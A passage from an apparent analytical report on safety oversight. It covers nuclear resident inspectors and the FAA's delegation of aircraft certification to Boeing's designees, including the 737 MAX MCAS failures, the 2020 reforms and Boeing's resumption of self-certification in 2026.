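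The first two measures are more convincing because a lenient inspector cannot easily hide a shutdown. The number of findings depends partly on how hard inspectors look and how they grade what they find, and King acknowledges that changes to the security thresholds explain some of the fall. All three measures also come from plants that received close to the old level of inspection, so they show that the plants improved under that level, but not that they would stay as safe with a third less inspection. King accepts that these trends cannot be used to calculate exactly how many hours are enough.

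To keep residents fully occupied as other work shrinks, King proposed giving them "a small amount" of what regional inspectors do now. When schedules allowed, residents would join inspections of engineering, emergency preparedness, security and the requalification of reactor operators. The staff's separate plan for security inspections would cut travel costs and make more use of residents, while leaving the riskiest matters to security specialists, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The NRC issued one of the new security procedures in June 2026 under its *Change Notice 26-024*.

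The Commission approved King's plan on 25 March 2026, with amendments. The main engineering team will visit every three years instead of every year. The team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will also come every three years, with two fewer members and a narrower brief. This second change matters because the NRC leaves minor faults to the plant's own corrective programme, which that team checks. The Commission also approved a new test for deciding which faults are more than minor. An NRC staff member formally objected to the test, but the agency has not published the objection or its reply.

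### Do the two changes together remove a check?

Specialists from the regional office provide a partial check on the resident inspector. They have traditionally carried out in-depth inspections in areas such as engineering design, radiation controls, security and fire protection, according to an NRC paper on resident staffing (1999). They don't usually repeat the resident's own inspections, so their visits aren't strictly back-checks. But the specialists have fewer ties to the plant and may notice something that the resident has stopped seeing.

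Visitors also help managers judge the resident. In a 1980s version of its chapter on objectivity, a copy of which is filed with GAO's report, the NRC told supervisors to draw on other inspectors' observations. If nobody who took part in a plant's periodic performance review raised a concern about the resident, the NRC counted that in the resident's favour. The lack of concerns is weaker evidence when fewer people have been to the plant.

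The loss is only partial, because visiting teams will still come, each plant will keep a second resident, and residents must still spend a week a year at another site. Residents may also learn useful things from working alongside specialists. But a visiting team that includes a resident is less independent of that resident, and when a resident takes over a specialist's task, one fewer outsider sees the plant.

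The combination also differs from what GAO proposed in 1983, which was to replace the five-year limit with more frequent outside checks, including monthly visits by supervisors. The NRC has since doubled the limit, while requiring supervisors to visit only once a quarter and sending specialists less often. GAO's evidence, even if sound, does not support lengthening tours and reducing outside checks at the same time.

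The NRC has defended the two changes separately. On tours, its staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. On inspections, King argues that the NRC will still cover every area it covers now, with more effort where the risk is higher, and that the residents, who are there every day, will catch emerging problems early. Because King's argument relies heavily on the residents, it makes it more important that the safeguards work if longer tours do affect their objectivity.

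As precautions, the Commission ordered training for residents in the specialist work they will take on, and said the NRC could adjust the programme again if safety performance declined significantly. But such a decline would be a late warning of leniency, since a resident can overlook faults for years before one causes a shutdown or an accident.

It also ordered a broad assessment of the cumulative effects of these and other regulatory changes. The staff aim to finish it in December 2028, about when the first residents reach the new limit. An inspector who arrived at a plant in late 2018 would have had to leave in late 2025 under the old rule and can now stay until late 2028. The NRC will therefore have little experience of how a ninth or tenth year affects an inspector when the assessment is due.

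## The case against overseers employed by the company: Boeing and the 737 MAX

Both sides in the dispute over tour length assume that the government pays the inspector, but Boeing's designees work for Boeing. Critics say that no rotation rule or code of conduct can fix this, because nobody can reliably oversee their own employer.

Their main evidence is the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account of how the FAA approved the plane is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. They often write like prosecutors, but they also quote many of Boeing's internal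 emails, and the case against the designees rests mostly on those emails.

### Why an employee might fail as an overseer

Dostert, an FAA safety engineer, argues in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls* that letting a for-profit company regulate itself is a flawed idea from the start. His argument is mainly about incentives. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. In Dostert's view, the deal made it impossible for Boeing's engineers and pilots to insist on training or design changes.

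Safety findings often involve judgement, so a designee can favour the company without being corrupt, breaking a rule or telling a lie. Most of what the designee hears about a system comes from colleagues who designed it and believe in it. Once the FAA has delegated a question, the designee may be the only person who checks it. If colleagues can reassure the designee slightly more easily than they could an outsider, a dangerous design can get through.

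Three unions representing FAA staff made a similar case in February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company will always make the right finding when it has a lot of money at stake. They also warned that audits after approval would probably miss unsafe features, and that by then the planes would be carrying passengers. The unions had an interest in keeping work inside the FAA, but they wrote this before the crashes.

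### From individual designees to a company unit

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed company employees or independent consultants as designated engineering representatives. In Dostert's account, Boeing recommended a candidate, and FAA engineers assessed the candidate's competence, ethics and knowledge of the rules before granting any authority. The amount of authority depended on those engineers' opinion, and designees could talk to them directly about safety problems.

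The FAA established the ODA programme in November 2005, and it was fully running four years later. Under ODA the agency authorises a company, and an experienced company can then appoint the members of its own ODA unit with little FAA involvement. The programme also opened delegation to more companies and more kinds of task. The FAA intended companies to approve well-understood, low-risk designs while its own engineers concentrated on safety-critical or novel ones. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

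Boeing chose, paid and supervised the members of its unit, who numbered about 1,500. It placed managers and advisers between them and the FAA's technical experts, and according to Dostert it required designees to get permission before contacting the agency. The FAA had partly wanted this because its experts were receiving too many enquiries. General Electric's ODA manager described a similar instruction from the FAA's New England office, which said it didn't have the staff to answer designees' questions.

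A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the earlier designees knew "we'd lose our livelihood" if they failed to decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The FAA can still remove a designee, but it seldom does, and removal can take years. In one case it became concerned about a designee's work in 1997 but didn't end the appointment until January 2001.

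The FAA also had few people to supervise Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, counted 45 employees in the Seattle office responsible for Boeing. Of these, 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. In 2020, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported 42 employees, including 23 engineers who did certification work as well as oversight. By either count, Boeing's unit had more than 60 designees for every FAA engineer in the office.

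The FAA had ample warning that this was not working well. In 2015 the Inspector General found that the agency's oversight of ODA companies often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of safety problems. That December Boeing and the FAA signed a settlement after the agency investigated and found that some of Boeing's designees were representing the company's interests instead of the FAA's. The settlement barred the holders of the unit's top two posts from advocating for Boeing.

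### What MCAS did

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The new engines were too large to fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the plane handled when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Engine thrust could now push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a turning manoeuvre that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance.

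Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the angle of attack was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching between them from flight to flight. A single fault could therefore start a dangerous cycle:

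1. The active sensor wrongly indicated a very high angle of attack.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser and pushed the nose down, without checking the other sensor.
3. The pilots brought the nose back up.
4. The sensor was still giving the false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

To stop the cycle, the crew had to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's controls.

In the original design, MCAS could operate only at high speed, under conditions that airline pilots rarely encounter, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't then reassess what would happen if one or more components failed.

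Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

The MAX version passed certification with one sensor because Boeing didn't rate an unwanted activation as hazardous enough to need a backup. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it, and federal guidance was based on a response within four seconds. In November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never lead to a catastrophic condition, so the simulator result was directly relevant to whether one sensor was enough.

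On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

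### How the safety assessments passed to Boeing

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The tasks it delegated late in the process included the two main safety analyses covering MCAS.

The FAA decided in April 2015 that its own engineers would approve the stabiliser analysis, but delegated the approval to Boeing in December 2016. The other analysis covered the flight control computer. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a version that needed corrections, and at the same time gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected one. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later. Dostert writes that an FAA manager in the Boeing office told the Inspector General that the agency had delegated MCAS because of limited resources and a tight schedule.

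The FAA staff responsible for Boeing also didn't know how much MCAS had changed. Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version on 30 March 2016. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA group that handled pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot had.

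Boeing didn't update the certification plans to include the change, and the FAA office that oversaw the company learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Some FAA test pilots in another Seattle office knew about it from taking part in the test flights, but they didn't tell the other offices. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions". Both accounts could be true if the people Boeing told didn't pass the information to those who needed to act on it.

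The international panel similarly found that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to "disconnected groups", so that nobody at the FAA could easily see what the whole system might do. The panel thought that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document that examines a particular certification question. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. None of the 88 issue papers the FAA produced on the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

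After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The reviewers found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". If they were right, a designee could have applied the rules correctly and still approved most of what went wrong.

### What the designees knew and did not pass on

The House committee describes the designees' position as "conflicted representation" and lists four cases in which they failed to tell the FAA something important.

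In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They wrote in their notes that if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. They put the plan to a designee, who agreed.

Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to the FAA as new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes called it new, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. But the employees had written that they wanted to avoid extra scrutiny, and someone acting for the FAA should have objected to that.

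The failure to report the ten-second simulator test is more serious. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four designees knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule required them to. The same documents give about four seconds as a typical reaction time, so the ten-second response may have been unusually slow. But the pilot was a professional test pilot, and most airline pilots flying the MAX wouldn't know that MCAS existed.

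Designees raised concerns about MCAS with their colleagues, but nobody took these concerns to the FAA. In December 2015 one designee asked by email whether the system was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot, another concern came up about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately" when it receives faulty data. Boeing decided that the repeated activation didn't violate any requirement and made only minor adjustments.

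These designees had identified the faults that later helped bring down both aircraft and were willing to raise them at work, so they hadn't stopped looking for problems. But they seem to have treated the faults as a matter for Boeing to settle, and the company's procedures made it harder to do anything else.

In the fourth case, the alert meant to warn pilots that sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. In 2017 a designee agreed to Boeing's plan to delay the repair until 2020 and didn't tell the FAA. The alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing was knowingly delivering aircraft that didn't match their certificate.

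The committee acknowledges that not all of these cases broke FAA rules. It attributes the designees' silence mainly to the lack of any duty to report what they knew, though there is also evidence that some were afraid.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its designees about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the committee the results. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee writes in one place that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they "perceived potential" pressure, which is a weaker claim. The figures also cover only people who answered, so they may not represent the whole unit of 1,500. Still, Boeing collected them itself, while the MAX was going through certification.

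Two senior managers on the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem. The FAA apparently did, and in November 2018 it opened a formal compliance action against Boeing over pressure on designees, unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before it responded, and the FAA rejected the response.

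Similar complaints have come from another manufacturer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) draws on seven named people with experience at the FAA, Boeing or General Electric. One of them, Richard Kucera, was an engineer in General Electric's aviation business. He described having to prepare engines for a test and then run the same test on behalf of the FAA, which he said "would cross a line that should not be crossed". Because the seven chose to come forward, their accounts can't show how common such conflicts are. Dostert is one of the seven, so the Senate report and his paper aren't fully independent evidence.

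### When FAA managers sided with Boeing

Boeing paying the designees does not seem to have been the only problem. Many of the FAA's own engineers were much tougher than the designees, but in several cases FAA managers overruled them.

One dispute was about the MAX's rudder cable, which flying fragments could cut if an engine broke apart. The danger was familiar from 1989, when fragments from a DC-10's engine severed its hydraulic lines and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to satisfy the safety rule without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, and the dispute went to a safety review board, which set up an expert panel.

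In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' approach didn't meet the minimum level of safety the rules required, and the board agreed. The manager responsible for the final decision replied that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, including 13 technical experts.

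Another dispute concerned Boeing's 787, whose wings are made largely of composite materials. Boeing originally put copper foil on part of each wing to spread the energy of a lightning strike and help keep the fuel from igniting. It later decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the new design. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision.

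An FAA official told the committee's staff that he thought Boeing had built the wings first so that a refusal would be very expensive. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers can build whatever they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. His reply describes the rules correctly but doesn't answer the complaint about pressure.

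An earlier case on the 787 had a clearer outcome. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the House committee and is also a Senate whistleblower, an FAA engineer proposed putting the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container in case of fire. Managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which approved the batteries without a container. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container, vented to the outside.

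Managers are entitled to overrule their engineers, and an engineer can be wrong. The battery fires support the engineer's judgement in that case, but no comparable event settled the disputes over the rudder cable and the foil. The committee's strongest criticism in the cable dispute is that management gave no persuasive answer to such a large group of experts.

A survey of FAA staff suggests that these quarrels weren't isolated. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit MITRE Corporation surveyed all 7,147 people in the FAA's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 of them, about 25 percent, responded. It also held 25 focus groups. The table gives results for the whole organisation and, separately, for its aircraft certification service, whose staff deal most directly with manufacturers.

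| Response | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure gets in the way of safety decisions | Certification service | 56% |
| The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | Certification service | 54% |
| The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | Whole organisation | 43% |
| Safety concerns will not be addressed | Whole organisation | 49% |
| Fear of retribution is one reason people don't report safety issues | Whole organisation | 34% |
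| My front-line manager supports safety | Whole organisation | 71% |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | Whole organisation | 69% |

Three-quarters of the staff didn't respond, and the survey took place while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was under heavy criticism. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to take part. But the answers fit the disputes over the rudder cable and the foil quite well. Most respondents trusted their immediate managers, and employees in the focus groups and interviews directed much of their criticism at senior leaders.

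Dostert argues that the FAA rewarded managers for helping industry. He writes that their bonuses depended partly on meeting companies' schedules, but attributes this to an unnamed "reliable source". The House committee's documents show that managers sided with Boeing, but not why. The managers may have wanted bonuses, admired the company, given in to pressure or honestly disagreed with their staff.

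### How much of the disaster this explains

The failures had several causes, and divided loyalty accounts for only some of them.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A designee agreed to play down MCAS in 2013 | Divided loyalty | The plan's stated purpose was to avoid extra certification work and training |
| At least four designees didn't report the ten-second test | Divided loyalty | They had the information, though no rule made them share it |
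| A designee accepted the delay in repairing the alert | Divided loyalty | The designee knew that the aircraft didn't match the approved design |
| Concerns about the sensor and repeated activation stayed inside Boeing | Missing information | Colleagues explained the concerns away, and designees had no easy route to the FAA |
| The FAA's Boeing office didn't know about the redesign | Missing information | Boeing hadn't updated the plans |
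| FAA test pilots knew about the redesign but other offices didn't | FAA management | Nobody at the agency was overseeing the whole certification |
| The FAA delegated the MCAS safety analyses | FAA management | It had too few engineers and a tight schedule |
| The FAA overruled its engineers on the rudder cable and the foil | FAA management | Government employees had objected and lost |
| Some designees were reluctant to report undue pressure | Fear of reprisal | 29 percent of survey respondents worried about the consequences |

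Some of these classifications are uncertain. A designee who said nothing about the ten-second test may have been loyal to Boeing, afraid of a manager, or convinced that the result didn't matter. The survey makes fear plausible, but it can't show that fear influenced any particular decision about MCAS.

Divided loyalty probably explains a good part of why warnings inside Boeing didn't reach the FAA. If one of the four designees had sent the simulator result to an FAA engineer, the agency would have had a strong reason to ask whether MCAS could safely depend on one sensor. It might still have approved the design, given how stretched its staff were and how its managers treated other objections.

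The designees' conflict of interest doesn't explain the original engineering mistake. Boeing chose to use one sensor and made MCAS more powerful without repeating the failure analysis, and it would have made those choices whoever employed the overseers. The conflict also doesn't explain why the FAA delegated the two safety analyses, or why its own offices didn't share what they knew.

The MAX is also imperfect evidence that nobody can oversee their employer. Boeing employees worked as designees under the old system too, and Dostert presents that system as a success, crediting it with the 747, 757, 767 and 777. He says the FAA certified the later ones with fewer staff in its Seattle certification office than it has today. If he is right, being on Boeing's payroll didn't prevent those designees from doing the job well. Under ODA, however, Boeing took over choosing the designees, judging their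 competence and controlling their contact with the FAA.

The comparison between the two systems is rough, because aircraft also became more complex and Boeing changed. The House committee looked only at Boeing's ODA unit, so its findings can't show how well designees perform elsewhere. The record better supports the narrower criticism that a company shouldn't select and supervise its own overseers while also standing between them and the regulator. Its support for a general case against company-employed overseers is weaker. Who pays the overseers may also matter, but the MAX case can't settle that, and experiments with inspectors in other fields are a better test.

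Replacing the designees with government inspectors would also have a drawback. The designees knew about the simulator test because they were Boeing engineers who saw internal documents and discussed problems with their colleagues. An FAA inspector at Boeing would need access to the same documents and enough expertise to notice one alarming result among them. In December 2020 Congress tried to keep the insiders while reducing the company's influence over them. It required the FAA itself to approve each member of an ODA unit and to give them advisers at the agency, but left them on the company's payroll.

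## The case for delegation under closer supervision: the FAA since the crashes

After the crashes, Congress kept the designees and told the FAA to watch them more closely, rather than giving Boeing's certification work to civil servants. People who defend that choice mostly accept that the MAX went badly wrong. They argue that the FAA could not do the work as well without the designees, whose divided loyalty can be dealt with through better supervision.

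### Why keep delegation at all

Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer at MIT, told senators in April 2024 that delegation of some sort is "here with us forever". The FAA can't be the world's leading expert on every new technology, he said, because the leading experts work at companies like Boeing. He said it needs staff who can talk to them and understand how a new technology affects safety. His testimony is in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). De Luis, whose sister died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also wants much tougher oversight of Boeing.

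The staffing numbers support his view. Boeing's unit still had more than 1,000 members in 2024, while the FAA office overseeing the company had about two dozen engineers when the MAX crashed. To replace the unit, the FAA would have to hire more people for that office than it ever has, and many of the qualified candidates would presumably be Boeing engineers.

Defenders also point to the safety record. In April 2019 the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, set up a Special Committee of five outside experts to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. In its January 2020 report, the committee judged the process effective and opposed anything that would "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The committee warned that radical change could jeopardise the level of safety aviation had reached in recent decades.

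The committee did think manufacturers should have to run safety management systems (formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards), which US rules then required only of large airlines. It also called for better workforce planning at the FAA and more attention to how pilot training differs between countries. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the MAX, was unimpressed, saying that "346 people died because the system failed."

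Flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating more. De Luis said that every major FAA law for 20 years had pushed more responsibility onto manufacturers, and Senator Ted Cruz noted at the hearing that commercial jets had no fatal accidents in 2023. But engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training improved over the same decades. Much of the progress also came before ODA, when the FAA still chose designees itself. The record is decent evidence that delegation can be safe, but not much evidence about whether it is safe to let the company run the unit.

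Another witness, the engineering professor Najmedin Meshkati, argued that Boeing was at fault, not ODA. He and de Luis had served on an official panel that reviewed Boeing's unit, alongside people from Gulfstream, Bell Textron, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. He said those companies "do ODA correctly". He may be right, but their representatives had an interest in defending an authority their employers hold, and a former General Electric engineer had already told the Senate about conflicts of interest there.

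The FAA's claim that the MAX's approval was "not self-certification" is legally correct, because designees must act independently of Boeing when they do delegated work. In practice, their independence depends on whether Boeing can retaliate against a designee who decides against it.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress had helped create the system it was now reforming. It had encouraged the FAA to delegate, as Elias (2021) notes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In October 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law requiring the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual. The agency could hold a function back only if an inspection or investigation gave it a reason to. The law came too late to affect the MAX's approval, but it would have made it harder for the FAA to take work back.

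The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that duty. It also amended the U.S. Code to require, from January 2022, the FAA's approval of each new designee in the unit of a company that designs aircraft or engines. The agency has 30 days to decide, and must consider the candidate's technical skill, knowledge of the rules and enforcement record. It can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The designee can appeal to the agency but not to a court.

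This restores much of the power the FAA had before ODA. The approval process will be an effective check only if the agency has enough staff to examine each candidate closely. Congress authorised just $3 million a year for it, enough for a small team.

To address designees' isolation from the agency, another section of the U.S. Code requires the FAA to assign its own safety staff to advise and monitor designees at the makers of large airliners and their engines. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a designee to talk to FAA staff. Boeing can therefore no longer require designees to ask permission before contacting the agency. A designee who had seen the ten-second simulator result could now send it straight to an FAA adviser, although the rule on contact doesn't require this.

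The act also made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with designees. Supervisors who do so can personally face a civil fine under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. Interference includes "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, and assigning duties that conflict with a designee's work for the FAA. The definition would be hard to apply to subtler pressure, such as a disappointing pay rise. Designees must report interference to an office at their own company, which investigates and sends its conclusions to the FAA, but they also have the right to contact the agency directly. Another part of the act amended the protections for aviation whistleblowers.

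The change most relevant to MCAS concerns when the FAA may delegate work, rather than the designees' position. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has verified the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. An FAA engineer would therefore have to check an assumption like Boeing's four-second reaction time before the company's unit could approve anything that relied on it. This protects equally well against designees who are loyal to the company and those who make honest mistakes.

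### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The act also ordered the review on which de Luis and Meshkati served. The panel's 24 members came mainly from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with ODA units. One managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing. The panel began work in March 2023, and its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, appeared in February 2024.

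The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and studied seven surveys run by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. A recommendation needed the support of 18 members, and nobody dissented from the final report. That unanimity is impressive because the panel included both union representatives and people from companies with their own ODA units.

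The panel's evidence has limits, though. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Tracy Dillinger, a NASA psychologist on the panel, told the Senate that, as far as she could recall, it had not spoken to any whistleblowers. De Luis told the senators that the panel had not done a statistically significant study. The interviews can show that some designees feared retaliation, but not how many did.

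Many of the fears were about ordinary managers. The same manager could set an employee's pay and have to investigate a safety report from that employee's team, which made some staff hesitate to report concerns. Employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's online reporting system, would keep them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager, but the panel couldn't confirm that anyone tracked those concerns or resolved them systematically.

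Boeing had tried to protect its designees. In 2021 it separated the administration of the unit from the design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme to give designees neutral advice. The panel thought the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and through the rankings that Boeing uses when it furloughs staff. Several details suggest that the reorganisation had not gone very deep:

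- Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
- An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.
- Some designees said that their bosses had begun to treat them differently, or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

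Retaliation through pay or reassignment is harder to prove than a threat. A manager can always give another reason for the decision, and the legal definition of interference would probably not cover most such cases.

The panel's findings suggest that FAA managers, and not only designees, can weaken oversight of Boeing. FAA employees described cases in which managers reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's own oversight team and Boeing's designees, without consulting either. In those cases, the designees had evidently taken a position that Boeing didn't like, and the FAA managers undercut them. Managers also undercut FAA engineers during the MAX's certification, and no reform of Boeing's unit would prevent this. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult their oversight team before deciding a disputed question.

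The main argument for delegation is that insiders know things the FAA doesn't. The panel also found that FAA staff had been asking designees about matters outside their delegated work, including suppliers and quality control. It objected that this put designees in an awkward position, and told the FAA to stop pressing them for such information. That is fair to the designees, who still have to work with the colleagues they would be reporting on. But House investigators had blamed much of the silence about MCAS on the lack of any duty to report. If designees report only on their assigned tasks, the public gets less of the benefit of having someone inside the company.

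At the Senate hearing, de Luis said that most engineers are ethical and will stand their ground, but that nobody should ask them to risk their livelihood to do it. He was especially troubled that some designees were contractors, whom Boeing could "show the door" more easily than permanent staff. The 2020 act explicitly allows contractors to serve as designees. De Luis wanted the FAA to make contractors the exception and to require the unit to be independent in decisions that affect a member's livelihood.

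### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight. Workers at Boeing had removed the plug to replace some rivets, then put it back without the bolts that held it in place. Senator Tammy Duckworth said that Boeing couldn't find any record of who had done the work.

This accident is weaker evidence against Boeing's designees than the crashes are. MCAS was a fault in the design, which the FAA approves once for each model, while the missing bolts were a fault in one aircraft. Every new plane needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for all MAX aircraft in 2019, and the Alaska plane was about two months old, so government inspectors, not Boeing's designees,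 had been responsible for its certificate.

An inspector looking at a finished plane probably wouldn't have noticed bolts missing behind the cabin wall. De Luis told the senators that "you can't inspect your way to quality", and that Boeing should have trained its mechanics never to leave a door in that state. As he understood it, workers could stop the production line only if their own safety was threatened. They wrote up other defects for someone to fix later, which could mean taking apart finished work, as happened with the door plug.

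The FAA responded by putting more of its own inspectors on the factory floor and limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It also kept control of airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, having taken over the 787's in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing had asked for a safety exemption so that a new version of the MAX could enter service, but withdrew the request under pressure a few weeks after the accident. The FAA did not certify the MAX 7, the smallest version, until August 2026. Requirements Congress introduced after the crashes had significantly prolonged the process, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

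### How Boeing got its certificates back

In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing's designees carry out the final checks on new MAX and 787 aircraft and issue their airworthiness certificates, alternating weekly with government inspectors. On 17 July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could issue all of these certificates from the following week (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

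The FAA's main evidence was that Boeing's designees and the agency's own inspectors had been producing similar findings. This is some of the most useful evidence in the dispute, because it compares company-employed overseers with government ones doing the same job at the same factories. If the designees had been approving aircraft without proper checks, they should have found fewer faults in their weeks than the inspectors found in theirs.

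The comparison was not a full back-check, however, because the two groups examined different aircraft. In a stricter test, a government inspector would have re-examined some planes that a designee had just passed, without the designee knowing which ones. The designees also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff, and Boeing wanted its authority back, so the company and the FAA both had an interest in careful checks during those months. The results show that Boeing's designees can match government inspectors under those conditions, but they don't show that the designees will keep doing so now that the comparison has ended.

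The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that government inspectors would stay in the factories and could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. That is a sensible use of their time, because someone watching the line is more likely to see a missing bolt than someone checking the finished aircraft. But Boeing is also building faster, and by summer 2026 the FAA had raised the MAX production limit to 47 a month. The designees are therefore taking over the final checks while the factory is under more pressure to deliver.

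### Have the designees' incentives changed?

The incentives inside Boeing have changed somewhat. A designee who repeatedly favours the company now risks losing the FAA's approval, and a supervisor who threatens a designee risks a fine. Both risks give people a personal reason to respect the designee unit's independence. The cases in which FAA managers overruled designees also suggest that some members of the unit were already willing to oppose the company.

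Most of the reforms add supervision, though. Advisers, audits and limits on delegation make the FAA more likely to catch a bad decision, but they don't make it easier for a designee to make a decision that Boeing dislikes. Boeing still decides on raises, promotions and furloughs, which matter to an engineer every year, whereas the FAA will seldom withdraw an approval. Boeing's leaders also had weak incentives to put safety first, since product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the annual bonus awarded to executives for 2022.

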